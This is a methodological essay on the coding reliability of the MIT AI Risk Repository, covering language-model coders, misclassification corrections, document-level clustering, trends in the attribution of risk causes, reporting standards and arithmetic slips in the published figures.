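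After doing this for every item, the researcher calculates how often the model did at least as well as each person. The model may fall short by a margin because it saves time and money. Calderon and colleagues suggest a larger margin for experts than for crowd workers, because experts cost more. The model passes if it is statistically good enough to replace at least half of the people.

The test was tried on ten datasets with six models and four prompting methods. Models passed on some datasets and failed on others, and the prompting method affected the results. A pass on one task is therefore poor evidence about another, so the builders of a risk database would have to run the test on their own entries.

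This standard is much better than an arbitrary kappa threshold because it compares the model with the people it would replace. But it is easier to meet when those people agree poorly with one another. A model could pass on the boundary between misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities simply because nobody codes it consistently. It could also pass by sharing the coders' mistakes. Passing overall is very weak evidence of reliability on rare subdomains, which hardly appear in a small sample.

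Another way to judge a model is to check whether its labels lead to the right conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether a feature is more common in one group of texts than another, once with the original human labels and again with the models' labels.

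The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Some of these errors were differences that did not exist in the human labels, and others were real differences that were missed, reversed or badly wrong in size. More accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions, but even highly accurate ones led to some. Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying a few rewordings of the prompt.

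The 31 percent figure was calculated by taking the human labels as correct, so it includes some cases where the model may have been right. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. Mistakes were most common where the evidence for a difference was borderline. This is a worry for risk databases because many of the Repository's subdomains differ by only one or two percentage points. Human labels for part of the data protected well against false findings, and statisticians have methods for correcting the counts with such a sample.

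### The case for a model as second coder

The strongest argument for using models is that a single person often does the coding now. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that extracting and coding everything in duplicate would reduce errors and bias. At 17 entries an hour, a second person would need about 100 hours to code all 1,725 entries. A model would probably cost tens of dollars and finish the same day.

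The team could use the model's codes to find entries to recheck, without adding those codes to the database. If the model disagreed with 17 percent of the existing domain codes, as in the *Catalog*'s test, people would have to review about 290 entries. They should see both codes without knowing which came from the model. They should also review a random sample of the entries where the two codes agree, because the human coder and the model may have made the same mistake.

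Models also make it practical to recode the whole database when the rules change. A team that split the "Other" code for Intent into "both" and "not stated" would have to reread about 520 entries, and few teams would do that by hand. A model could apply the new rule to every entry and mark the uncertain ones for a person to check.

The same approach could help explain why the share of entries with AI as their Entity fell from 51 to 42 percent between 2024 and 2026. If one model codes all the entries with one prompt and the share falls by a similar amount, the newer documents probably differ from the older ones. If the share doesn't fall, the human coders may have changed how they applied the rule. The model's errors would matter less for this comparison than for a single count, provided that the error rate was about the same in old and new entries. Someone would have to check the rate on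 a sample from each period.

A model's literal reading can be useful even when its codes are wrong. *Qualitative coding schemes meet language models* (Fusaroli, 2026) describes a workshop where doctoral students used models to study how people repair misunderstandings in conversation. When a model applied the codebook literally, its disagreements with experienced annotators could reveal an unwritten rule, a gap in the scheme or a case that the text couldn't settle. In the drone example, the model's two repeated mistakes would show the team that the codebook lacks a rule about malfunctioning weapons. Adding one would help future human coders as well as the model.

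## How coding errors change the counts

Some codes will be wrong, whether people or language models assign them. Content analysts call this misclassification, meaning that an entry is put in a different category from the one a reference standard, such as a panel of careful experts, would give it. These mistakes raise some percentages and lower others, by different amounts.

### Why rare categories grow and common ones shrink

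Suppose the coders of a 1,500-entry database find 80 percent of the entries that belong in a category and wrongly include 1 percent of those that don't. The table applies these rates to a rare category and a common one.

| | Truly 1% of entries | Truly 40% of entries |
|---|---|---|
| True members | 15 | 600 |
| True members found | 12 | 480 |
| Other entries wrongly included | 15 | 9 |
| Reported count | 27 | 489 |
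| Reported share | 1.8% | 32.6% |

The rare category's count nearly doubles because 1,485 entries lie outside it, and wrongly adding 1 percent of those brings in about 15, as many as truly belong there. The common category loses 120 entries that belong in it and gains only nine that don't. If someone filters the spreadsheet for the rare category, more than half of the rows they get won't belong there.

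If p is the true share, s the proportion of true members that coders find, and f the proportion of other entries that they wrongly include, then:

reported share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when a category's true share is about 4.8 percent. The counts overstate smaller categories and understate larger ones.

The rates are roughly what we would expect if a coder got one entry in five wrong and spread the mistakes evenly over the other 23 subdomains. Each subdomain would then receive about 0.9 percent of the entries that belong elsewhere. Real coders' mistakes are less even, because they mostly confuse neighbouring categories, such as misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities, and hardly ever put an entry about data centres' water use under AI welfare.

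The reported counts limit how many false inclusions there can be. In Slattery and colleagues' table of Entity by Intent, exactly a third of the AI welfare entries fall under each of three combinations, which suggests that there are only three. If the coders had wrongly put 1 percent of the other entries in this subdomain, it would have at least 15. Their rate of false inclusions here can't be much above 0.2 percent, so the main worry is that they missed some entries.

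### A matrix for several categories

When there are more than two possible codes, a team needs to know which wrong codes the coders chose. A misclassification matrix has a row for each correct code, showing how the coders distributed the entries that should have received it. The invented matrix below describes coders who often choose AI because an AI system is the subject of the sentence, even when the code in the reference standard is Human.

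| Correct code | Coded Human | Coded AI | Coded Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| AI | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Other | 10% | 20% | 70% |

To get the reported share of a category, multiply each number in its column by the true share for that row, and add the results. If the true shares are 46 percent Human, 32 percent AI and 22 percent Other, the reported share for AI is:

0.46 × 20% + 0.32 × 90% + 0.22 × 20% = 42%

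The same calculation gives 38 percent for Human and 19 percent for Other. The results nearly match the AI Risk Repository's published figures of 42 percent for AI, 38 percent for Human and 20 percent for Other. Yet in this example people cause far more of the risks than AI systems do, and the coders classify 79 percent of the entries correctly.

A four-point lead for AI is weak evidence about which cause is more common, because a moderate, one-sided coding error could reverse the order. None of this shows that the Repository's coders make such errors.

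Errors can also cancel out. If coders move ten entries from 7.1 to 7.2 by mistake and another ten from 7.2 to 7.1, both percentages stay correct although 20 rows are wrong. These errors don't affect readers who need only the percentages, but they can mislead anyone who uses the individual rows.

Coding errors also distort comparisons between groups. If old and new entries both have the error rates from the first example, a true difference of 10 percentage points between them would appear as 7.9 points. If the error rates differ, the groups can appear to differ when they don't. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, warn that even highly accurate automated classifiers can produce misleading results when researchers use their labels in statistical analyses. They reviewed communication research and found that most scholars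 ignore the problem. The same arithmetic applies to human coders.

### Correcting the percentages

A team that knows its error rates can run the calculation backwards. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula for this in 1978, for medical screening tests that miss some sick people and wrongly flag some healthy ones:

true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

For the rare category, this gives (0.0179 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), which equals the true share of 1 percent. With several categories, the equivalent step is to invert the misclassification matrix.

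In practice, the Repository's team has to estimate the error rates from a sample. Suppose an expert panel agrees on reference codes for 300 entries drawn at random from the 1,480 that the team has coded for cause. These results are invented.

| | Panel: AI | Panel: not AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database: AI | 93 | 36 | 129 |
| Database: not AI | 12 | 159 | 171 |
| Total | 105 | 195 | 300 |

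The original coders found 93 of the 105 true AI entries, or 89 percent, and wrongly coded 36 of the other 195 as AI, or 18 percent. With these rates and the published share of 42 percent, the formula gives a corrected share of 34 percent.

The formula assumes that the error rates in the sample also hold for the entries being counted. A team that measured its errors on clearly worded government reports would correct too little if it applied those rates to vague preprints. The formula is also unreliable when s is close to f, because coders then choose the category about as often for entries that don't belong in it as for those that do.

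The correction is most needed for rare categories, but it also works worst for them. Suppose a sample contains 250 entries that do not belong to the category with a reported share of 1.8 percent. If the true rate of false inclusions is 1 percent, there is about an 8 percent chance that the sample will contain no false inclusions, which would give a corrected share of 2.2 percent. There is about an 11 percent chance that it will contain five or more. Five would give a corrected share of −0.3 percent, which is impossible. A sample of this size would also include only two or three true members of the category, far too few to estimate how many the coders miss.

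#### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a more flexible approach called prediction-powered inference. They designed it for cases where a model has labelled everything and people have labelled a small random sample, but it works equally well when both sets of labels come from people. To estimate a percentage, the researcher measures how far off the full set of labels is in the sample, then subtracts that error from the figure for the whole collection.

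In the invented sample, the database has 43 percent AI and the panel has 35, so the database is 8 points too high:

corrected share = 42% − (43% − 35%) = 34%

The answer matches Rogan and Gladen's here, but the assumptions are weaker. The coders' error rates can vary from document to document, as long as the sample is random and the panel's codes are right. The margin of error is about 4 points, compared with about 5 using the panel's codes alone. The gain would be larger if the coders were more accurate.

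The method fails if someone picks the sample by hand. For example, if the team sends the panel the entries that its coders had flagged as unclear, the correction will be too big, because those entries are the most likely to be wrong. Correcting the percentage also doesn't fix the entries themselves. The database would still list hundreds of them under the wrong Entity, and nobody would know which ones.

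#### When there is no panel

Many teams have two ordinary coders and no reference standard. Bachl and Scharkow (2017), in *Correcting Measurement Error in Content Analysis*, showed how content analysts can use the data from their reliability tests to correct their results, while most would only report a coefficient. This is a good idea, but two coders' disagreements don't show who was right, so the correction depends on assumptions about how coders make mistakes.

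Suppose Ana and Ben decide whether each of 100 entries belongs in a category. Both say yes to 41, both say no to 41, and they disagree on 18, which gives a kappa of 0.64. Suppose also that they are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently. The results still fit very different true shares:

| What each coder does | True share |
|---|---|
| Misses 18% of members, never includes others | 61% |
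| Misses 10% of members, wrongly includes 10% of others | 50% |
| Misses no members, wrongly includes 18% of others | 39% |

A third coder would help tell the three explanations apart, but only with many hundreds of entries, because their predictions are close. All three coders would say yes to about 34 percent of entries under the first explanation, 37 percent under the second and 39 percent under the third.

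If Ana and Ben share a mistaken rule, the corrected figure will be wrong too. If a passage truly supports two readings, it has no correct code. For those entries, a team can at best report a range, calculating the percentage once under each reading.

### Why uncertainty should come from documents

Even if every entry were coded perfectly, another team that found different documents in the same literature would get different percentages. Researchers usually estimate the size of this difference by treating each entry as a separate piece of evidence. For a share of 42 percent among 1,480 entries, this gives a margin of about 2.5 points either way.

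That margin is too narrow, because entries from one document resemble each other. Nahema Marchal's 2024 paper on the misuse of generative AI has only Human codes for Entity, while MITRE's chatbot taxonomy has none. Including Marchal's paper raises the human share with every entry it contributes, so ten entries from it provide much less information about that share than ten from different documents.

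Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If m is the number of entries per document, and ρ measures how alike the entries within a document are (0 if no more than entries from different documents, 1 if identical), the variance grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

When documents differ in size, m should be the size of the document that a typical entry comes from. In the Repository, m is roughly 30 coded entries because a few long documents supply many of the entries. Nobody has published ρ for the Entity codes. If ρ is 0.1, the variance is 3.9 times as large and the margin grows from 2.5 points to about 5. If ρ is 0.3, the margin is about 8 points.

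A team that has the spreadsheet doesn't need to guess ρ. It can bootstrap by resampling the 72 documents with codable risks instead of individual entries. Each time a document is drawn, all its entries enter the sample together.

The share of multi-agent risks depends on whether somebody found one report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, which probably supplies most of the 53 entries. The choice between resampling entries and resampling documents therefore matters a great deal for this category. Resampling entries would put the share between about 2.3 and 3.9 percent. Resampling documents leaves the report out of 37 percent of the samples and includes it at least twice in 26 percent. If the report supplies 45 of the entries, the share is about 0.5 percent in samples without it and 5.5 percent in samples that include it twice.

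Documents that borrow from each other aren't fully independent either, so it would be better still to draw related documents, such as Weidinger's three, as a group. If a reader only wants to know what these 74 documents contain, the counts have coding error but no sampling error.

### The fall in the share of risks attributed to AI

In 2024, Slattery and colleagues reported that 51 percent of the risks came from AI systems and 34 percent from humans. By 2026, the figures were 42 and 38 percent. The shares may have changed because the team added a different kind of document, because the coding changed, or because researchers now attribute more of the risks to humans.

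The 2026 figures understate the change because they still include the original entries. The team had coded about 668 entries for cause in 2024 and 1,480 by 2026, so it added about 812. AI entries rose by 281, from about 341 to 622, and Human entries rose by 335, from about 227 to 562, so the added entries were about 35 percent AI and 41 percent Human. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the AI share of the added entries is between 33 and 36 percent.

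This calculation assumes that the percentages are shares of the coded entries, not of all 1,725 entries. The assumption is safe because the shares for AI, Human and Other add up to 100 percent. If they were shares of all the entries, every entry would have a code, but only 1,480 do.

It also assumes that the team didn't change the original codes, which is harder to confirm. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative described its update procedure in December 2024, it mentioned coding new documents but not going back to old ones. In 2025 the team added a subdomain for multi-agent risks to the Domain Taxonomy, and the five documents coded under it are all among the last 14 in the list of 74. If the team had reread the older documents for multi-agent risks, it would probably have found at least one that belonged in the subdomain. But newer documents may discuss the subject more, and the team could have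 revised the causal codes without revising the domains.

Rows may also have been deleted, since version 4 grew by about 87 fewer entries than the MIT AI Risk Initiative announced. If 87 older rows were deleted and all of them were original entries coded as AI, 41 percent of the added entries would be coded as AI. If none of them were, the share would be 31 percent. Both extremes are well below 51 percent.

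Recoding the original entries would matter more. If it had lowered their AI share to 42 percent, the added entries would also be at 42 percent, and the whole change would come from the recoding. Anyone who saved the 2024 spreadsheet could check for this by comparing it with the current one row by row.

#### Most of the change happened early

The version from April 2025 makes the story less tidy.

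| Version | Coded entries | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | about 668 | 51% | 34% |
| April 2025 | 1,390 | 41% | 39% |
| 2026 article | 1,480 | 42% | 38% |

The entire fall took place by April 2025. By the same arithmetic, the entries added between August 2024 and April 2025 were about 32 percent AI. The 90 or so added after that were between 42 and 73 percent AI, a wide range because rounding has a large effect on so few entries. A few dozen deleted rows could change this last estimate completely. If it is roughly right, though, it is evidence against a steady trend, either in how researchers write or in how one coder reads them. It fits better with the AI share differing from one batch of documents to the next.

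The 16-point gap between the original and added entries probably reflects more than chance in which documents were found. The margin of error for the difference is about 9 points if ρ is 0.1 and about 15 points if ρ is 0.3, so at the higher value the gap only just exceeds it.

#### Separating new sources from new coding

From version 2 onward, the team stopped using separate people for extraction and coding. Every added entry therefore differs from every original entry in both the age of its source document and the arrangement used to code it, so no analysis of the existing codes can separate the effects of the two.

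Recoding a mixed sample would show whether a gap between the original and added entries comes from the documents or from how they were coded. The team could shuffle about 300 original entries with about 300 added ones, hide the existing codes and dates, and have the same people code them all. Because those people apply one standard throughout, any gap that remains must come from the documents. The table shows three possible results.

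| AI share of original entries | AI share of added entries | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 35% | The documents differ |
| 43% | 43% | The coding changed |
| 47% | 39% | About half of each |

The sample should include a few entries from every document, with weights to restore the true proportions, because a simple random draw would take too many from the longest documents. At 17 entries an hour, each coder would need about 35 hours to code 600 entries.

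Recoding would still miss changes in how finely the extractor divides the risks, because the recoders would be working with rows that were already divided. If the extractor began to copy every subcategory of misuse but only the main categories of technical failure, the human share would rise even if every row were coded correctly. To detect this, someone would have to extract the risks again from a few old and new documents.

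Until somebody does this, the 2024 and 2026 percentages shouldn't be presented as a trend. The 2026 figures alone are also not enough to establish that AI is the more common cause, because the margin of error for the four-point lead is about 4.6 points if every entry is independent, and about twice that if ρ is 0.1.

### From counts to priorities

The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that its mission is to help society "understand, prioritize, and manage risks from AI". Many readers will want to use the counts for the second of these, and the natural argument goes like this:

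1. The database has few entries on a risk.
2. So published frameworks rarely list it.
3. So researchers neglect it.
4. So it deserves more work.

Slattery and colleagues sometimes come close to making this argument. They suggest that the database can guide research priorities, and give the example of human-caused risks before deployment, which they say receive minimal attention. They also say that the limited attention to AI welfare "deserves attention until we can confidently rule out AI sentience". The argument can go wrong in a different way in each case.

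#### AI welfare

AI welfare appears in two of the 74 documents, a 2016 literature review and a 2025 paper on systemic risks. This count is probably about right. Even if the coders missed the subject in two others, it would appear in only about 5 percent of the documents, so general frameworks rarely list AI welfare.

The selection rules exclude specialist work, so the counts don't show that researchers neglect AI welfare. Measuring neglect would require counting the people working on AI welfare, or the money spent on it, and comparing that with a judgment of how much the subject needs.

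Even if AI welfare is neglected, whether it deserves more work depends on how likely AI systems are to have experiences that matter morally, how badly people might treat them, and whether more research would help. The stated reason for concern, that nobody can yet rule out sentience, is about likelihood. It would be just as good a reason if half the documents mentioned AI welfare, so the low count adds very little to it.

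A topic's rarity in the database isn't enough to show that it is a promising research field. One source document mentions aliens as a possible cause of AI risk, which makes aliens even rarer in the database than AI welfare, but this doesn't make alien-caused AI risk a promising field.

#### Risks before deployment

Coders marked 13 percent of entries as Pre-deployment and 25 percent as Other, which includes risks that occur both before and after deployment. The share of entries that involve the pre-deployment stage could therefore be anywhere from 13 to 38 percent.

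Of the 18 documents added in versions 3 and 4, 12 have at least one Pre-deployment entry, but those 12 list more Post-deployment risks.

It is also unclear what share would count as too low. Having three options on a coding form is no reason to expect a third of the entries in each. A chatbot can give users dangerous medical advice only once people are using it, so one would expect most of the harms in a general list to come after deployment. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that judging the right distribution requires evidence about how frequent and severe the risks are, which they didn't collect. They still think the imbalance may warrant attention, because people who focus on deployed systems could overlook threats from development itself. That concern is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the exact share and would also apply at 30 percent.

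Low counts for a stage in the Timing code also don't show that the stage deserves more work, because the code records when a risk occurs, and people can often prevent it much earlier. Hate speech that a model produces for its users is coded as Post-deployment, but a developer might prevent it by filtering the training data months before release. Someone who used the 13 percent to argue that researchers ignore the development stage would overlook all work of this kind.

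#### What is missing, and the claim about forecasting

The article states that the database doesn't capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. It recommends that future researchers assess likelihood and severity, and suggests combining the taxonomy with expert ratings when setting priorities. One expert who reviewed an early draft of the Causal Taxonomy had asked for severity and probability to be included because policymakers would want them, but the team left this for later work.

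Yet the same article calls the Repository "essential infrastructure for forecasting risks from emerging AI technologies" and says it provides an empirical foundation for projecting AI's future. This claim is too strong. To estimate the chance that AI-generated fake news will change an election result, a forecaster needs a definition of the event, a deadline, and some record of how often similar things have happened. A Repository entry gives the risk's name, a description and a page number. This is useful for identifying risks to forecast, but it doesn't help the forecaster estimate how likely they are.

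Trends in the counts are a poor guide to how quickly new dangers are emerging. Multi-agent risks rose from no entries in 2024 to 3 percent of entries by April 2025 because the team created the category that spring and added Hammond's report in the same release.

The paper also predicts that new kinds of risk will emerge where its domains meet, for example when advanced language models control robots. The spreadsheet is badly suited to finding these because each entry gets only one domain. A risk that involves both system failure and overreliance appears under only one of them, so a search for entries coded under both would return nothing.

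## What a coded risk database should report

Most people who use a database's figures never see how its makers arrived at them, so the figures are easy to misreport. *Regulating AI* (2026), which compares reports by US state committees on AI with academic research, describes the AI Risk Repository as a collection of "over 700 risks" from 65 documents. The 65 documents belong to the April 2025 version, which had 1,612 entries, while "over 700" fits the first version, which had 777 entries from 43 documents.

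*Regulating AI* also compares two sources that were coded under different rules. For each subdomain, it compares the share of committee reports that mention a risk with the share of Repository documents that do. The researchers could assign a committee's risk to several subdomains, but the Repository's coders could choose only one per entry. A warning about AI-generated disinformation could therefore count under both misinformation and misuse in a committee report, but under only one of them in a Repository document. This would make the committees' lists look broader than they are.

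### What the existing guidelines cover

Medical researchers have written reporting checklists for many types of study. Several cover part of the work of building a coded risk database, though none was designed for one.

PRISMA 2020, the best-known reporting guideline, is a 27-item checklist for systematic reviews that Matthew Page and colleagues published in 2021. Reviewers who follow it report where they searched, how many people screened each record and extracted data from each document, whether those people worked independently, what software they used, and any changes to their registered plan. But they could satisfy every item without reporting any measure of agreement between coders.

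A 2024 extension of PRISMA covers living reviews, which their authors keep updating. Under it, authors report what has changed since the previous version. This suits the Repository, which had four versions in 16 months. But the extension mainly covers new studies that change a review's findings, and the counts in a risk database can also change when its makers redefine a category, even if nobody adds a document.

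PRIOR, a 2022 checklist by Michelle Gates and colleagues for overviews of health care reviews, adds an item on overlap, which has authors explain how they identified and handled studies that appear in more than one review. The makers of a risk database should do the same, but they first have to decide when two differently worded risks are the same, which PRIOR doesn't cover.

Allison Tong and colleagues wrote ENTREQ in 2012 for people who combine the results of qualitative research, such as interview studies. Of these checklists, it most closely describes how the Repository's team built its taxonomies. Authors who follow it report who did the coding, how they did it, and whether their themes came from the material or from an existing framework. ENTREQ doesn't require a measure of agreement, which is unsurprising because many qualitative researchers object to such measures.

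GRRAS, published in 2011 by Jan Kottner and colleagues, is a 15-item checklist for reporting studies of reliability and agreement. Researchers who follow it describe how they chose the raters and the things rated, whether the raters worked independently, and how uncertain the results are. A database team that did so would publish nearly everything a reader needs to judge a kappa or alpha. However, the checklist doesn't cover how the material was divided into separate things to rate. Patients and X-rays are already separate, but a database team has to decide where each entry starts and ends in running text.

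Cochrane and other organisations that produce systematic reviews back the 2025 RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) guidance. Its main principle is that reviewers remain responsible for their results when they use AI. They should report which tool they used and for what purpose, and justify relying on it. This is sensible, but each team must still decide how accurate a model must be before it may assign risks to categories.

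A team could follow all six documents and still not explain how it divided its sources into entries, although that decision affects every percentage it publishes.

### PRIMER and the description of mitigations

In 2026 the Repository's parent project proposed PRIMER, a shared standard for reporting mitigations (measures that reduce AI risks). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* presents the project's mitigation database, which sorts 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks into 23 draft subcategories.

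A common way of describing mitigations would be useful. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, by Saeri and colleagues, found that frameworks describe them in inconsistent terms. *Unmitigated?*, also by Saeri and colleagues, found that 71 of the 100 largest companies in the study reported at least one mitigation, but rarely linked it to a specific risk. The Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting scheme for organisations that develop AI, released a new version of its framework in May 2026, but a company can still describe its whole process for managing risk without naming any risk it faces.

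PRIMER standardises how mitigations are described, but that doesn't make a database of them reliable, because two coders can still put the same well-described measure in different categories. For example, a framework might recommend that "an outside firm should assess a model's dangerous capabilities before release". The project's draft taxonomy gives independent risk assessments as an example of risk management, third-party audits and evaluations of dangerous capabilities as examples of testing and auditing, and third-party capability assessments as an example of third-party access. A coder could defend any of these three categories, however precisely the framework describes who does what and when.

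### A reporting list

The table lists what a team should publish about a coded risk database, the reason for each item, and what the Repository's team has published so far.

| What to report | Why readers need it | What the Repository's team provides |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for dividing text into entries | It decides how many rows each subject gets | Copies categories and subcategories as written, with no rule on how many levels to copy |
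| Codebook, with a version number | Codes made under different rules aren't comparable | Definitions and a history of drafts, with some inconsistencies |
| Who coded each entry | One coder's habits can look like a trend | The number of coders, but not who coded what |
| Each coder's codes from before any discussion | Anyone can then calculate agreement | One code per entry |
| Agreement for each category, with an interval | A good overall figure can hide a bad category | Nothing for coding, only for screening |
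| Overlap between documents | Copied items aren't independent evidence | No measure, but a table of which documents cover which subdomains |
| Counts by entry and by document | A few long documents can dominate the entries | Both |
| Entries nobody could code, with reasons | They change what a percentage is a percentage of | Most of them |
| Changes between versions | Recoding can look like a change in the literature | Dated releases with lists of new documents |
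| Any model used, with its version, settings and prompt | Nobody can repeat the work otherwise | Full settings for the screening software; people did the coding |

Publishing a codebook lets other people find its weak points. Jaworski and Sutton published the instructions for the language model that classified company reports, including a test for boilerplate (text too generic to carry information). A statement is boilerplate if it would fit equally well in any company's report, but it belongs one level higher if it names a specific area of risk without a concrete response. One of their examples of boilerplate mentions "operational and reputational concerns", which a careful reader might say names two specific areas of risk and so belongs one level higher. Coders are likely to disagree about such cases, and nobody outside the team could have noticed this without the instructions.

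The Repository's definitions need the same attention. In the main article, Slattery and colleagues define Other for the Entity question as a risk that arises from interaction between people and AI, or whose cause is ambiguous or unspecified. In the supplement, they define it as a cause that is neither human nor AI, or is ambiguous. The source document in which aliens cause the risk fits the supplement's definition, but no code in the main article covers it. The project's members also disagree about the Domain Taxonomy. *Unmitigated?* calls the subdomains mutually exclusive, while the Repository's article says that the domains are not.

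A permanent identifier for every category would prevent some mistakes, such as confusing fraud with weapons because domain 4 has two numbering schemes. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, criticise the Repository for offering its taxonomy only as spreadsheets, which they don't consider machine-readable. They object that the files don't formally define what their columns and categories mean, so programs can't combine them with other data without a person's help. They note that IBM's AI risk atlas does use a machine-readable format.

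*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people, records whether each claim comes from the reviewed paper's own observations, a participant's reported concern, a prediction or earlier literature. If the Repository had a similar column, its users could exclude risks taken from earlier literature before counting. Filling it in during extraction, when the passage is already open, would also be much quicker than reading 74 reference lists later.

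The other feature is a log of corrections. The review's first author checked the codes against the published definitions in two later passes and dated every change. The log lets a reader tell a change in the coding from a change in the literature. The Repository's users can't do this for the fall in the share of risks attributed to AI. Because the same person did the coding and the checking, the log isn't evidence that anyone else would agree with the codes.

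A log could also list deleted and merged rows. The releases that the MIT AI Risk Initiative has announced add up to about 1,870 risk categories, but the database has 1,725 entries, and such a list would help explain the gap.

### How well the Repository does

The team deserves credit for publishing far more than most of its source documents did. It registered its protocol before the search and disclosed the two exclusion rules it added afterwards. Its extractors tried to copy each risk word for word and recorded the page number. The team keeps a public log of accepted and rejected documents, and its data are free to download from the Open Science Framework, a site for sharing research materials.

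The paper also reports unusually complete settings for its screening software, ASReview. Another team could load the same records, choose the same ranking models and stop after the same number of consecutive irrelevant records. It even discloses the use of Anthropic's Claude for feedback on the writing, in line with the RAISE guidance.

The plans for updates are less consistent. In December 2024, the MIT AI Risk Initiative planned to release an update every quarter in 2025, including any changes to the definitions of risks. It released two that year, and the 2026 article describes two reviews a year. Missing an ambitious schedule isn't a serious fault. The Initiative has also promised to say clearly on the website if the Repository stops being updated, and other databases should do the same.

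The Repository is weakest on how text was divided into entries, who coded each entry, and how far coders agreed on the codes, probably because PRISMA, the usual standard for systematic reviews, hardly covers these areas. The team followed PRISMA and reported its search and screening in detail. A checklist made for coded databases might have prompted the team to keep a second set of codes from the start, when it had only 777 entries.

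### Checking the sums

Readers can check many of the published figures with a calculator. Most of the Repository's totals are correct. For example, the documents found by each route add up to 74, and the screened and unscreened records add up to 17,288.

Some of the figures on coding don't add up. The article in *Patterns* gives 1,480 entries coded for cause, 136 with too little information and 87 that didn't fit the definition of risk:

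1,480 + 136 + 87 = 1,703

The database has 1,725 entries, so 22 are missing from this account. Their descriptions may have been too broad to code, a reason the paper mentions without giving a number. For the Domain Taxonomy, the paper reports 1,506 coded entries and gives no breakdown of the other 219.

The article also gives two figures for the share of risks that people cause. It is 38 percent in the results and 37 percent in the advice to regulators. Similarly, Other is 21 percent in the introduction and 20 percent in the supplement's table. Each pair adds up to 100 percent with the 42 percent for AI:

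| | AI | Human | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results and supplement | 42% | 38% | 20% | 100% |
| Introduction and advice to regulators | 42% | 37% | 21% | 100% |

The figures probably come from two slightly different copies of the spreadsheet, which could differ by a single entry. If 554 of the 1,480 coded entries were Human and 304 were Other, the rounded shares would be 37 and 21 percent. Moving one entry from Other to Human would change them to 38 and 20. The discrepancy is trivial in itself, but it's a good reason to publish the raw counts and record which copy of the data each figure comes from.

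The supplement posted with the article contains a different mistake. It reports that human-caused risks appear in "65 out of 74 documents (85%)", but 65 out of 74 is 88 percent. The supplement's table marks 63 documents, which is 85 percent, so the error is in the count.

The same paragraph gives eight more counts, all also too high for their percentages. Of the nine counts, those for Human, Intentional and Pre-deployment are each two too high, and the other six are each one too high. A spreadsheet formula that counts every filled cell could explain this pattern. Human, Intentional and Pre-deployment are the first columns under the group headings Entity, Intent and Timing, so the formula would have counted both the group heading and the column heading in those three columns, and only the column heading in the rest.

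The supplement also calls the 42 percent of risks that come from AI systems "a majority", wording that probably survived from the 2024 version, where the figure was 51 percent. These are ordinary slips in a long paper, and none of them changes a conclusion. But errors that anyone can find by adding three numbers got through drafting and peer review, so it's hard to be confident that no coding errors did, since those are much harder to see.

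### Coding everything twice or only a sample

Coding everything twice takes less time than one might expect, and time is the main objection to doing it. The estimates in the table are based on guesses that a second person codes 17 entries an hour, that the two coders differ on a quarter of the entries, and that they spend five minutes discussing each difference. They are also based on guesses that 15 percent of the original codes are wrong and that the process corrects four fifths of the errors it covers.

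| | Random sample of 400 | All 1,725 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Second coding | 24 hours | 101 hours |
| Discussion, for two people | 17 hours | 72 hours |
| Total | about 40 hours | about 173 hours |
| Cost at $50 an hour | about $2,000 | about $8,700 |
| Wrong codes left in the database | about 210 | about 50 |

If each entry took ten minutes instead, the second coding alone would take about 290 hours for the whole database and 67 for the sample.

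Whether the extra money is worth spending depends on how people use the database. For estimating percentages, coding a sample twice is nearly as good as coding every entry twice. The sample gives the rate of agreement to within about four percentage points, and the team can use the results to correct its published shares. Coding the other 1,325 entries twice would improve the corrections a little, but it would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from which documents the team found. Even with perfect coding, that uncertainty is plausibly five to eight points either way for the share of risks attributed to AI.

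Some users, however, depend on the individual rows. Slattery and colleagues encourage companies to use the subdomains as a checklist and auditors to build test scenarios from the specific risks. An auditor who filters the spreadsheet for security vulnerabilities will miss any that the coder filed elsewhere, and knowing that 15 percent of codes are wrong doesn't help the auditor find the misfiled ones. For these users, double coding everything is worth $8,700, a small sum compared with the salaries of the people who built the database.

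If the team can't double-code the whole database, it could double-code every new entry, a sample of the old ones, and every entry in the smallest subdomains. A release the size of version 4, with about 200 new categories, would need only about 12 hours of second coding. If the sample showed that coders often confuse two subdomains, such as misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities, the team could double-code everything in both.

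Testing whether the extractor divided the documents sensibly would require a second person to extract the risks from some of them without seeing the existing rows. Double-coding can't test this, however many entries it covers. Eight documents would take perhaps four days, at half a day each. I would put this second extraction ahead of double-coding the last thousand entries, because nobody has figures on how much extractors differ.

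### How to word a count

People who repeat a database's figures tend to shorten them, and often overstate them as a result. An MIT Sloan article described the first version's 777 entries as "777 different risks", although many entries overlap. Golpayegani and colleagues cite the Repository for the statement that at least 74 frameworks for AI risk exist. That is true, but 74 is the number of documents that met one team's criteria, and the team rejected 91 of the 122 documents recommended after the first search.

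A good sentence about a count names the thing counted, the total it comes from, the version, and the coding rule. "AI causes 42 percent of AI risks" has none of these. A fuller version would be:

"In the December 2025 version of the AI Risk Repository, coders could classify 1,480 of 1,725 entries by cause. Of these, 42 percent present an AI system as the cause and 38 percent present people as the cause. One person chose each code, and nobody has measured how often a second person would agree."

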